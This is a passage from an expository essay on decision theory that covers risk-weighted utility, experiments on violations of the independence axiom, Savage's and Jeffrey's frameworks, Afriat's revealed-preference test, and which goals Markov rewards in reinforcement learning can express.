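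Buchak calls this the proliferation of beliefs and desires. It prevents us from using one of Rhoda's choices to predict another, because the acts have no outcomes in common. Pettigrew doubts that this would be fatal, but his version avoids it because his factors tie the utility of each pair to the utility of receiving the same outcome for certain. With r(p) = p², for example, Rhoda must assign a value of exactly 81 to a gamble that gives a 90% chance of 100 and otherwise nothing, whereas the general recipe would allow any value.

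Buchak had doubted that any redescription could be this restrictive and still be consistent. Her own attempt failed when two outcomes of a gamble had the same utility, because they could be put in either order and their numbers depended on the order. She grants that Pettigrew solved this problem by treating such outcomes together. But his restrictions come from her theory, since they permit exactly the preferences that her axioms permit.

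She replies that Pettigrew's utilities don't describe anything we can recognise in Rhoda. Moving the zero point of Rhoda's utility scale shouldn't change how she ranks anything, but with his factors it can, as the coin toss shows.

| Utilities of losing and winning, if certain | Losing the toss | Winning the toss | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 100 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| 100 and 200 | 150 | 100 | 125 |
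| −200 and −100 | −300 | −50 | −175 |

On each scale, the toss has the value Buchak's theory gives it, a quarter of the way from losing to winning. But winning ranks above losing on the first and third scales and below it on the second. If there is a fact about which of the two Rhoda likes better, Pettigrew's numbers can't reflect it. The third scale also reverses his explanation, because it puts a lucky win (−50) above a guaranteed gift of the same prize (−100). Buchak concludes that Pettigrew's utilities are a "muddle" of two attitudes, how much Rhoda values things and how much weight she gives to risk.

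Buchak also objects that decision theory is about choosing means to ends, and that Pettigrew's pairs mix the two. Pettigrew answers that people care how results come about. In a case based on one by the philosopher Bernard Williams, someone must either kill one prisoner or let a firing squad shoot twelve, including that one. He can reasonably think that prisoner's death is worse if he does the killing than if the squad does. Pettigrew sees no reason why caring about how a result comes about should be allowed in moral cases but forbidden in gambles.

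He may be right that Rhoda is allowed to care how she got a prize, but it doesn't follow that she does. We can ask her Dreier's question, whether 100 is worth less to her when she wins it on a coin toss. If she says yes, some redescription of her outcomes is true of her, even if Pettigrew's numbers don't measure the difference correctly. If she says that the prize is the same either way, but that she won't rely on a coin to get it, she is knowingly breaking independence. We couldn't learn this from her choices, which are the same in both cases.

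Pettigrew has a separate argument against a Rhoda who gives the second answer. He thinks the value one gives an act should be an estimate of the utility it will produce, and that Rhoda's estimates are worse than they need to be. Suppose she can bet on heads or tails, and each bet pays 100 if it wins and nothing if it loses. She values each bet at 25, while Eulalie, who maximises expected utility, values each at 50. One bet will turn out to be worth 100 and the other 0. If we measure error by squaring the distance from the truth, Rhoda's total is 75² + 25² = 6,250 and Eulalie's is 50² + 50² = 5,000, however the coin lands.

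This shows that Rhoda's estimates, taken together, are further from the truth. As Buchak points out, it doesn't show that Rhoda will ever choose an act that is worse in every state. The result also depends on squaring the distances, which counts large errors as disproportionately bad. Without squaring, both women have a total error of 100.

### What people say about their own choices

Savage made the Allais choices himself when he first encountered the problem. He then changed one of them and wrote that this corrected an error. If everyone reacted like Savage, it would hardly matter whether Broome or the agent decided how to describe the outcomes in the Allais problem, because agents would themselves conclude that their original choices were mistaken.

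Experiments that record only choices can't show why people violate independence. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky gave 72 people hypothetical choices with prizes in Israeli pounds. In one problem, 82% preferred a certain 2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the other, 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. The second problem is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from both options, so holding both of these preferences violates independence. But the people who held both might have feared disappointment, or weighed risk as Rhoda does, or made a mistake they would have been glad to correct.

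In 1974, Paul Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for the independence axiom as well as the choices, and many went on violating it. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that Humphrey and Kruse got the same result in 2024, again after presenting Savage's arguments. These people, then, did not think they had made a mistake. That doesn't yet justify redescribing their outcomes, since a person can reject independence without thinking that there are two kinds of "nothing".

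Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, found much more support for the axioms. They first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow, illustrating the rules with coloured circles instead of formulas. The rules included six axioms, among them transitivity and independence, and the opposite of each. If someone picked transitivity and chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters could give her A rather than C without asking her to choose between them. People picked the axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time, so they weren't just agreeing to whatever they saw. The percentages in the online appendix fit a sample of 110 people, 60% of whom picked all six axioms.

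The same people then chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Those who had picked an axiom broke it about as often as those who hadn't. When Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the conflicts, they changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases and gave up the axiom in 13%. In just over a third of cases, they kept both the axiom and the choices that broke it.

The 47% support Dreier's view, because they suggest that people who are free to excuse their choices often don't. The unresolved cases are harder to interpret. People could change their choices, drop the axiom, do both or do neither, but they could not say that two outcomes with the same prize were different to them. Someone who thought so would see no conflict and have no reason to change anything, so her responses would be indistinguishable from those of someone who was confused or had stopped paying attention.

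Those who revised their choices may not have thought harder. In a shorter online experiment on the independence axiom, people who scored lower on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to revise their choices to fit the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck treat this finding as only suggestive.

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the original data one axiom at a time. They asked whether people were more likely to revise choices that broke an axiom than choices that broke its opposite. People were more likely to do so for transitivity and for the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that a lottery chosen from three should still be chosen when one of the others is removed. There was no robust effect for independence, the axiom at issue in the Allais problem, or for the other three axioms. They then tested irrelevant alternatives alone in a new experiment with 451 people, and confirmed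 the original results with smaller effects.

Going home when your host brings out the cocaine also violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. People may be more willing to call a violation a mistake in the laboratory because an extra lottery on the list isn't evidence about anyone's character. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out. That would be a problem for Dreier too, since a question about Hᵣ and mountaineering is at least as hard to follow as a question about independence.

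In *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes*, people picked the axioms significantly less often than Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects did, and more of those who broke an axiom dropped it and kept their choice. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) also reports a criticism that Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure may exaggerate how compelling people find the axioms. If the way we ask affects the answer this much, a person's verdict on one occasion is weak evidence of how she saw the options when she chose.

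People may also invent excuses. Once we show her the conflict, someone who chose A and D without thinking about disappointment may say, and even believe, that she would have been very disappointed to draw the losing ticket in B. We can reduce this risk by asking her before she chooses whether it matters to her how she ends up with nothing, much as Nielsen and Rehbeck asked for rules before choices.

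Now suppose that she receives lottery A or B as a gift, with no choice, which is a case her excuse wasn't made for. If she gets B, she hasn't passed up a certain million, so drawing the losing ticket is ordinary bad luck. With the utilities we gave the disappointed chooser earlier, B is now worth 90.1 to her and A is worth 90, so she should be slightly more pleased to receive B, whereas Rhoda should still be more pleased to receive A.

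## What states and acts must stand for

The cases of Maurice, Herb and Rhoda raised the question of what counts as one outcome. A decision problem also contains states and acts, and a theorist who can choose these freely can change what the theory recommends.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives an example with two states and two options, which we can call X and Y. The agent has no idea how probable either state is.

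| Option | Utility in state 1 | Utility in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 2 |
| Y | 1 | 7 |

An old rule, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is to treat states as equally likely if you have no probabilities for them. X then has an expected utility of 5 and Y has 4. Suppose we split state 2 by something that makes no difference to either option, such as whether it is raining in Lima. Each of the three states now has a probability of 1/3, so X has an expected utility of (8 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4 and Y has (1 + 7 + 7)/3 = 5. If we split state 1 instead, X has 6 and Y has 3. A theorist could therefore recommend either option by choosing which state to split.

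The rule violates what Gustafsson calls State-Individuation Invariance, the condition that splitting a state into two duplicates should not change whether one option is at least as good as another. An agent who has a subjective probability for state 2 satisfies this condition because she must divide that probability between the duplicates. If she gives state 2 a probability of 1/2, she might give 1/8 to rain in Lima and 3/8 to no rain, and X would still score 8 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/8 + 2 × 3/8 = 5.

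Gustafsson proves that every plausible rule for choosing without probabilities has the same problem as Laplace's. Suppose X pays 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, while Y pays 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. An agent with no idea which state is likelier should be indifferent between them. If state 2 is split in two, X pays (2, 1, 1) and Y pays (1, 2, 2), and the invariance condition requires her to remain indifferent. A third option, Z, pays (2, 2, 1). Z is Y with the first and third states swapped, so she should be indifferent between Y and Z, and therefore between X and Z. But Z is never worse than X and is better in the middle state. To avoid the contradiction, a rule must violate a principle that seems obvious. For example, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case treats X and Z as equally good, because the lowest payoff of each is 1.

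Probabilities solve the problem only for an agent who has them. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) ask how likely it is that all cydophines are abordites, when you don't know what either word means. Counting the possible answers, yes and no, suggests 1/2, but counting the four ways the two classes could be related suggests 1/4. Gilboa et al. think it is irrational to pick one of these numbers and then act as if you had grounds for it.

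### Savage's four demands

Savage's theorem derives an agent's probabilities from her preferences, so the theorist doesn't have to choose them. In return, it makes strict demands on what can count as a state, an outcome or an act:

- Each state determines the outcome of every act.
- The agent's choice has no influence on which state obtains.
- The utility of an outcome is the same in every state.
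- Every function from states to outcomes is an act, and the agent has preferences among all of them.

The second demand matters whenever people act to change what will happen. Suppose a smoker values a long life at 100 and a short one at 0, and the pleasure of smoking adds 5 to either. If the states are "long life" and "short life", smoking is better by 5 in both, so she should smoke whatever their probabilities. But she thinks she has an 80% chance of a long life if she quits and a 60% chance if she doesn't. Quitting is therefore worth 80 to her, and smoking is worth 60 + 5 = 65.

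To use Savage's theory, she needs states that smoking can't influence, such as how her body would respond to it. The four possibilities are that she lives long whatever she does (probability 0.6), lives long only if she quits (0.2), lives long only if she smokes (0), or dies young whatever she does (0.2). With these probabilities, she gets the right answer.

Each of these states is a list of what would happen if she quit and what would happen if she smoked. *States of nature and the nature of states* (Karni, 2017) defines states generally as functions from acts to outcomes. With two acts and two outcomes, there are 2² = 4 states.

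Karni applies this definition to Savage's example, in which a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage uses two states, a good egg and a rotten egg. Karni treats breaking the egg into the bowl and breaking it into the saucer as two tests that could give different results, which makes four states. If the cook trusts both tests, he assigns zero probability to the states in which they disagree, which leaves Savage's two. The number of states then depends on the cook's beliefs, so the theorist doesn't have to choose it.

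Karni also wants states to be tied to things that people can observe and agree on, but his definition only partly achieves this. If the smoker quits and lives to ninety, she can rule out two of the four states. She can't tell which of the other two was the true one, because she never learns whether she would have lived as long if she had kept smoking.

### Acts that nobody can perform

Savage's fourth demand makes the list of acts much longer. If acts are functions from the smoker's four states to two lengths of life, there are 2⁴ = 16 of them, of which only two are real. Another gives her a long life in the state where she would die young whatever she did, and a short life in the other three. She could not do this even in principle, but the theory requires her to compare it with quitting.

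Sixteen acts form 120 pairs, and she will only ever face a choice between one of them. Her preference between quitting and smoking can't violate the theory by itself, because whichever she prefers, some assignment of probabilities to the four states supports it. To show that her preferences are incoherent, we have to ask her about the other 119 pairs. With three real acts and three outcomes, there are 27 states and about 7.6 trillion formal acts.

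Gilboa and colleagues conclude that giving up completeness loses less than economists often suppose, since nobody could make most of the comparisons it requires. They also find Savage's axioms more convincing when the states are given in the problem, like the colours of the balls in an urn, than when a theorist has to construct them.

The fourth demand is reasonable enough when the outcomes are sums of money. In a race between two horses, a bookmaker can attach any payment to a win for either horse or to a dead heat, so every function from results to payments is a bet that someone could place. The demand is harder to accept when the description of an outcome includes the state in which it occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory gives the example of drinking lemonade in hot weather. If this is an outcome, the demand requires an act that produces it in cold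 weather, which is impossible.

The same thing happens when outcomes mention what the agent turned down. Suppose Maurice chooses his holiday before he knows whether it will rain. One formal act gives him "home, having turned down Rome" if it rains and "home, having turned down mountaineering" if it doesn't. But if Rome was the only trip he was offered, dry weather can't make it true that he turned down mountaineering.

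This creates a conflict within Savage's theory. Savage's version of the independence axiom is plausible only if outcomes include everything that matters to the agent, such as disappointment at having passed up a certain million. But the more the outcomes include, the more impossible acts there are, and if we remove those acts, there are no longer enough preferences to prove the theorem.

### Aumann's letter to Savage

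In a letter to Savage dated 8 January 1971, the economist Robert Aumann objected to the third demand, that utilities should not depend on states. In his example, a man's wife needs a dangerous operation, which he thinks she has an even chance of surviving. He can win $100 by betting either on her survival or on the toss of a coin. He prefers to bet on her survival, because money would mean little to him if she died.

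Savage defined an agent's beliefs through bets of this kind. If you would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, you consider the first more probable. This definition wrongly implies that the husband thinks his wife is more likely to survive than the coin is to land heads.

Suppose winning $100 adds 5 to his utility if his wife lives and 1 if she dies. The bet on her survival is worth 1/2 × 5 = 2.5. A bet that pays with probability q, whether or not she lives, is worth q × (1/2 × 5 + 1/2 × 1) = 3q. He is indifferent between the two when q = 5/6, so an observer who assumes that $100 is always worth the same to him will conclude he gives his wife a 5/6 chance of survival. But his choices fit many other probabilities equally well.

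| Probability that she survives | Utility of $100 if she lives | Utility of $100 if she dies |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 15 | 0.6 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 3 | 3 |

In each row, the probability of survival multiplied by the utility of winning if she lives is 2.5, and the corresponding product for her death is 0.5. Every bet therefore has the same value in all three rows, and no choice among bets can tell us which row is true of him. The same trick works for any number of states. If P is the agent's real probability function and Q is any other that gives some probability to every state, then

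P(s) × u(x, s) = Q(s) × [P(s)/Q(s)] × u(x, s),

where u(x, s) is the utility of outcome x in state s. We can replace P with Q, as long as we multiply each state's utilities by P(s)/Q(s).

Savage's third demand selects the last row of the table, which is the wrong one. This can happen even if the husband violates no axiom. If his wife's death makes every sum of money worth a fifth as much to him, his bets are coherent, but the theorem assigns him a belief he doesn't have.

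If her death changes him in other ways, the axioms may exclude him instead. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines that the husband would become more cautious, so that x dollars have a utility of x if his wife lives and √x if she dies. The husband still thinks she is as likely to live as to die. He can bet either that she dies or on an event with a probability of 1/10 that can occur only if she lives. If the prize is $100, the first bet has an expected utility of 1/2 × √100 = 5 and the second 1/10 × 100 = 10. If the prize is $9, they have expected utilities of 1.5 and 0.9. He therefore seems to think her death less likely than the other event when the prize is large and more likely when it is small.

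This violates an axiom that requires him to rank events the same way whatever the prize. But his beliefs haven't changed, and Baccelli denies that becoming more cautious after such a loss would be irrational. So the theory excludes this agent only because his bets are a poor measure of his beliefs.

Savage admitted that Aumann's difficulty was serious. One can try to avoid it by including the wife's survival in the outcomes, so that "$100 and she is alive" always has the same utility. But then the fourth demand requires an act that produces this outcome in the state where she dies. Savage was prepared to accept this, and wrote that he could imagine that "the lady dies medically and yet is restored in good health to her husband".

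Karni finds it far-fetched that people reason like this, and suggests the trouble comes from treating her death as a state. On his definition, the states are "the operation would save her" and "the operation would not save her", assuming she will die without it. The husband can then imagine a perfect cure that would save her in either state. With her safe, he can compare a bet that the operation would have worked with a bet on the coin. If he thinks the operation has an even chance, he should be indifferent, and we recover the right probability.

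No bookmaker could settle the first of these bets, because if the wife took the perfect cure, nobody would find out whether the operation would have worked. Karni accepts that we would have to rely on what people say they would choose. Baccelli argues more generally that any complete solution to the problem must use preferences that go beyond choices. Adding axioms can help, but only if they are the right ones. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* compares two sets of axioms for agents whose utilities depend on the state. One set guarantees a unique probability function, while the other depends on an auxiliary probability that the theorist picks arbitrarily.

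### Small worlds

Savage knew that nobody describes a decision in as much detail as his theory requires. He distinguished the grand world, whose states and outcomes include everything the agent cares about, from small worlds, which leave most of it out. He designed his axioms for the grand world but thought people could apply them to a well-chosen small world.

In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) shows how hard it is to choose states and outcomes well. Someone is deciding whether to buy health insurance, and describes the states as good and poor health and the outcomes as levels of income. But money may be worth more to her when she is ill, because she has to pay for things she used to do herself, or less, because she can't enjoy it. Being insured might also make her less careful, so her choice could affect her health. To keep the value of an outcome from depending on her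 health, she has to add details to the outcomes, such as how much help she would get from friends and charities. Her states then have to determine these details too. Bradley thinks that it is usually possible, with care, to satisfy any one of Savage's requirements, but that satisfying them together is very difficult because they call for different amounts of detail.

A small world can also give the wrong probabilities with no sign of error. Suppose a woman thinks a hot weekend and a cold one are equally likely, and she can bet on either to win a crate of lemonade. The crate is worth 10 to her if friends visit and nothing if they don't. The chance of a visit is 90% if it is hot and 30% if it is cold. Betting on hot weather is therefore worth 1/2 × 9 = 4.5, and betting on cold weather is worth 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. If we leave out the friends and give the crate a single utility, we will infer that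 she thinks a hot weekend is three times as likely as a cold one. This is Aumann's problem again, except that it comes from leaving out the friends rather than from unusual tastes.

Savage saw that a small world could satisfy his axioms and still mislead. He thought the danger was remote, but admitted he had no practical test for it. The statistician Glenn Shafer made this a central criticism in *Savage Revisited* (1986). The outcomes in a small world are themselves uncertain prospects, and how much someone values them depends on her beliefs about what the description omits. Adding detail might therefore change her probabilities as well as her preferences, and she can't check by working out the grand world first.

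Even in a small world, a person can violate the theory by preferring bet A to B, B to C, and C to A. But Savage's defence of small worlds leaves us unsure whether the person is incoherent or we have left something out of the small world.

### Jeffrey's propositions

Richard Jeffrey removed most of Savage's demands by treating acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, which are true or false. "It rains tomorrow" can be a state for a farmer and an outcome for someone performing a rain dance. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true if she wants to.

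The average we took over Maurice's two evenings works for any proposition p. Each way it could be true, pᵢ, is weighted by its probability given p:

V(p) = Σ P(pᵢ | p) × V(pᵢ).

The smoker can use "long life" and "short life" after all, because the formula uses the probability of a long life given each act. Smoking has a value of 0.6 × 105 + 0.4 × 5 = 65, and quitting has a value of 80. (Philosophers disagree about whether these are the right probabilities when an act is evidence for something that it doesn't cause.) Splitting a proposition doesn't change its value, because the probabilities of the parts add up to the probability of the whole. The agent also doesn't have to rank impossible acts, since the theory applies only to propositions that the agent thinks could be true.

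Preferences can still violate the axioms of Jeffrey's theory. Its most distinctive axiom, Averaging, requires that if p and q can't both be true, "p or q" is neither better than both nor worse than both. Someone violates this axiom if she would be glad to hear that her daughter will marry either Tom or Harry, but less glad to hear that it was Tom and less glad to hear that it was Harry. Because Averaging is weaker than independence, it doesn't directly exclude the usual Allais choices.

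The theory also determines an agent's beliefs less precisely than Savage's does. Suppose we know only that someone prefers dry weather over not knowing the weather, and prefers not knowing over rain. If we set the value of not knowing at 0, each of these rows fits those preferences.

| Probability of dry weather | Value of dry weather | Value of rain |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | −2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1 | −1 |
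| 3/4 | 2/3 | −2 |

In each row the weighted average is 0, as required. The example has very few preferences, but adding more doesn't remove the problem. Ethan Bolker, the mathematician who proved the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory, showed that even a full set of preferences that obeys all the axioms may fit two probability functions that disagree about which of two propositions is more likely. Economists who want to infer beliefs from choices have found this unacceptable. The philosopher James Joyce thinks it is as it should be, and that we can add axioms about which propositions the agent considers more probable, which in effect means asking Aumann's husband what he believes.

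Bradley prefers Jeffrey's framework because it lets people describe their decisions in whatever way they find useful. Maurice can then count his two evenings at home as different propositions, which removes his cycle as before. Bradley agrees with Broome that consistency can't constrain people who never have to be indifferent to such differences. But he thinks this indifference can come from a person's own values instead of from rationality. Someone committed to treating people impartially has to ignore whether a patient is her cousin. If her preferences among patients form a cycle, she can't remove it by pointing out that one of them is her cousin unless she gives up that commitment. On this view, Maurice's cycle is a fault only if he has some commitment that makes what he turned down irrelevant, and the theory doesn't require him to have one.

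### Building states from descriptions

In *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern start without states or outcomes. Their agent compares instructions made up of simple actions and tests, such as "if the forecast is good, go to Rome; otherwise stay at home". They prove that if her preferences among instructions obey certain axioms, we can use those preferences to construct states and outcomes, as well as probabilities and utilities, for which she maximises expected utility.

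Their main axiom is called cancellation. Suppose two equally long lists of instructions prescribe the same actions the same number of times, however the tests turn out. Then the agent must not prefer every instruction on one list to its counterpart on the other. The fruit trader violates this because he prefers each item on the list "apple, banana, cherry" to its counterpart on "banana, cherry, apple", although the two lists contain the same fruits.

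Cancellation also rules out some of the preferences that independence rules out. Suppose Maurice prefers "Rome if the forecast is good, otherwise home" to "mountains if the forecast is good, otherwise home". Then he must not prefer "mountains if the forecast is good, otherwise the office" to "Rome if the forecast is good, otherwise the office". If he did, we could put his two preferred instructions on one list and the two he rejected on another. Both lists would prescribe Rome once and the mountains once if the forecast is good, and home once and the office once if it isn't.

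We can therefore check a person's preferences without deciding what the states are or asking about acts that she couldn't describe, but the result depends on the words she uses. If the trader's simple actions include "take an apple instead of a banana" and "take an apple instead of a cherry", his two lists no longer match, so his choices don't violate cancellation. Blume, Easley and Halpern can also represent an agent as treating two logically equivalent tests as different if she doesn't realise that they are equivalent. Their theory can therefore describe people whose choices change when someone rewords the options, but it gives no grounds for criticising them for it.

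### Doing without complete worlds

Dewey's proof gave a number to every complete history, and many other theorists assign utilities to complete descriptions of the world. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, an online essay from 2020, argues that coherence doesn't require this. The essay relies on Jeffrey's theory and Bolker's axioms, in which one can always divide a proposition further. An agent can therefore have coherent values for all the propositions it considers, even if none of them describes a complete world.

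One of its examples is an agent that wants someone to press a certain button at some time, and doesn't care when. A simple utility function over infinite histories can represent this preference, assigning 1 to histories in which someone presses the button and 0 to the rest. But no program could calculate that function by reading a history from the beginning, because even if nobody has pressed the button after a million years, someone still might.

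The agent can still have sensible values for propositions. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.5 to someone pressing the button this week, 0.3 to someone pressing it later and 0.2 to nobody ever pressing it. "Someone presses it this week" has a value of 1. "Nobody presses it this week" has a value of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, the chance that someone will then press it later. The average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, which is the overall chance that someone presses it. If the agent valued both possibilities for this week at 0.6 or less but kept the overall value at 0.8, it would violate Averaging. So its values can be wrong even if it never assigns a number to an infinite history.

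This is a good reason not to require agents to have utility functions over complete worlds, but a theorist can still fit values to any behaviour. Let the value of each proposition be the probability that the fruit trader accepts all three of the dealer's offers, given that the proposition is true. These values satisfy Averaging because conditional probabilities do. Refusing an offer has a value of 0, and accepting it has a higher value as long as he might still accept the rest. The trader therefore does best by these values when he pays three pennies to get his apple back.

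## Which restrictions make the theory exclude something

The fruit trader could pay three pennies for his own apple and still do best by his own values, because nothing limited what those values could be. Economists who test whether shoppers maximise utility had the same problem and dealt with it by restricting the utility function.

### More is better

Suppose an economist records the prices a shopper faces each week and the basket of goods she buys. The outcomes are baskets, and the economist wants to know whether some utility function ranks each basket the shopper bought at least as high as every other basket she could have afforded. With no restriction on the function, the answer is always yes, because a function that gives every basket the same utility fits any purchases.

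Economists exclude this function by assuming that the shopper is never satiated. Whatever she has, she would prefer some slightly different basket, usually because it contains more of something. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat showed which purchases this assumption rules out.

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a banana | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
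| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 apple, 2 bananas | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 apples, 1 banana | 5 | 4 |

In week 1 she could have bought two apples and a banana and had enough left for a third apple. If more is better, she passed up something better than two apples and a banana, so she must strictly prefer the basket she took. In week 2 she could have bought one apple and two bananas with money to spare, so by the same reasoning she strictly prefers two apples and a banana, and her preferences form a cycle.

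Economists say that a shopper reveals a preference for one basket over another when she buys it although the other cost no more. If the other cost less, the revealed preference is strict. By Afriat's theorem, a utility function without satiation fits a finite list of purchases if and only if the revealed preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. The proof looks for two numbers for each purchase t, a utility uₜ and a positive number λₜ, which measures how much utility a little more money would have added that week. For every other purchase s, the numbers must satisfy

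uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of basket s − cost of basket t),

with both costs at week t's prices. For our shopper this gives u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding the two leaves λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible if both are positive. If they could be zero, setting u₁ = u₂ would satisfy everything, and we would be back to the function that gives every basket the same utility.

When suitable numbers exist, Afriat uses them to build a function that is continuous, never falls as the basket grows, and has diminishing returns. Assuming diminishing returns therefore doesn't rule out any further lists of purchases.

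Passing Afriat's test may not mean much either. In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed measuring the test's power by how often people who choose at random would fail it. He took the idea of random choice from Gary Becker, who had imagined consumers picking anywhere along the line of baskets that use up their budget. Suppose our shopper has 5 to spend each week and can buy fractions of a fruit. She fails only if she buys fewer than 5/3 apples in week 1, when apples are cheap, and fewer than 5/3 bananas in week 2, when bananas are cheap. If she picks each week's basket at random, with every point on the budget line equally likely, each of these has a probability of 1/3, so she fails one time in nine.

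The test's power depends heavily on the budgets. If the shopper has 11 to spend in week 2, she can't fail, because every basket she might buy then would have cost more than 5 in week 1. But a shopper who chooses at random, has 5 to spend and faces each set of prices for ten weeks fails about 97% of the time.

All of this assumes that a banana is the same outcome at either price. A shopper who enjoys serving expensive fruit can say that she got something different each week, and then her purchases no longer conflict. If we don't allow her to say this, the restriction is strong, and it rules out the fruit trader's behavior too. Suppose the outcomes are combinations of fruit and money, and more money is always better. The trader could have kept his apple and his three pennies, but he ended up with only the apple. No utility function of this kind fits him. Shah later accepted that coherence theorems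 constrain an agent once we assume that there are resources and that the agent has no preferences about how they get used. He complained that people rely on this assumption without stating it.

### Reward that depends on the moment

Reinforcement learning usually restricts the utility function in another way. A machine learns to maximise its total reward, and the reward at each step normally depends only on the action and the world-state, a snapshot of the world at that moment. Researchers call this a Markov reward. The history-matching function depends on everything the agent has done so far, so this restriction would seem to exclude it.

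In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways a designer could describe a task for a learning machine: listing the policies she would accept, ranking policies, or ranking sequences of events. They prove that each way can describe tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The designer accepts four policies, one for each direction, and no Markov reward makes those four better than all the others.

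A smaller example shows why. A robot alternates between the kitchen and the hall whatever it does, and in each room it either beeps or stays silent. Alice wants it to beep in exactly one room and doesn't care which. Let K(b) be the total reward it collects in the kitchen over its lifetime if it always beeps there, and K(s) the total if it stays silent there. Let H(b) and H(s) be the same for the hall. (If later rewards count for less, the totals include the discount.) The robot's four policies are then worth

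| Policy | Total reward | Acceptable to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Beep only in the kitchen | K(b) + H(s) | yes |
| Beep only in the hall | K(s) + H(b) | yes |
| Beep in both | K(b) + H(b) | no |
| Beep in neither | K(s) + H(s) | no |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to K(b) + K(s) + H(b) + H(s), and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. So whatever the rewards are, the acceptable policies can't both be worth more than both unacceptable ones.

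This proof assumes that the robot's actions don't affect where it goes. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a more general argument. How good an action is in a world-state depends on its immediate reward and on the most reward the agent could collect afterwards, and neither depends on what the agent's policy does elsewhere. So if beeping and silence are both best in the kitchen, and both are best in the hall, every combination of them is best.

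Abel and colleagues also checked how common such tasks are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in batches of 200, mostly in environments with four world-states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, they found sets that no reward could express. The proportion of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their procedure for checking a task solves a system of linear inequalities, as Afriat's does, and returns a suitable reward function if there is one.

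A Markov reward is much less restrictive if we only want to fit a single agent. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that for any policy without memory or randomness, we can set the reward to +1 when the agent follows the policy and −1 when it doesn't. The fruit trader, who swaps every time, has such a policy if the world-state consists of the fruit in his hand and the fruit on offer, so a reward of 1 for each swap makes him an ideal maximiser. The restriction affects a trader who swaps an apple for a cherry the first time and refuses the same swap the second time. A Markov reward can fit him only if it makes swapping and refusing equally good, and then we can't use it to predict which he will do.

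A utility function fits even that trader better if we put more into the world-state, such as the number of swaps he has already made. We can also express the robot's task if the world-state includes what the robot did in the last room, because we can then reward it for doing something different. If we keep adding the past to the world-state, it eventually contains the complete history so far, and then no policy needs memory.

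Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify the preferences for which a Markov reward is enough. They start with preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, they have a utility function, and we can define the reward at each step as the amount by which the latest experience raises the utility of the history. But whoever computes this reward may have to remember everything that has happened. To avoid that, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. Write t·A for the lottery A with some experience t added at the beginning. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each experience t such that, for all A and B,

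u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

Under the fifth axiom, what happens first may shrink the difference between two possible futures, but it can't reverse which is better. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward represents them, with γ(t) discounting later rewards. Alice's preferences violate the fifth axiom because she wants the robot to stay silent in the hall if it has just beeped in the kitchen, but to beep in the hall if it was silent in the kitchen.

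The other four axioms also exclude some goals that engineers care about. Suppose a taxi company wants to save as much time as possible while keeping its average safety margin at zero or above. Its slow route saves no time and has a margin of 0. Its fast route saves ten minutes but has a margin of −1, so the company prefers the slow one. Leaving the taxi in the garage saves no time and has a margin of +1. If each route is mixed with an even chance of staying in the garage, the mixture with the slow route still saves no time, while the mixture with the fast route saves an average of five minutes with an average margin of 0. The company now prefers the mixture with the fast route, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with constraints like this can also violate continuity. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a designer who expresses a goal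 as a reward has to assume that all outcomes are comparable, which rules out preferences like Jane the electrician's about singing and space travel.

The fruit trader, however, satisfies all five axioms. Suppose each experience in which he follows his policy has a reward of 0 and leaves the future undiscounted, while each departure has a reward of −1 and discounts everything after it to zero. His total is then 0 if he never departs from his policy and −1 if he ever does. This is Dewey's all-or-nothing function minus 1, and the same construction works for every deterministic agent without memory.

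### Simplicity

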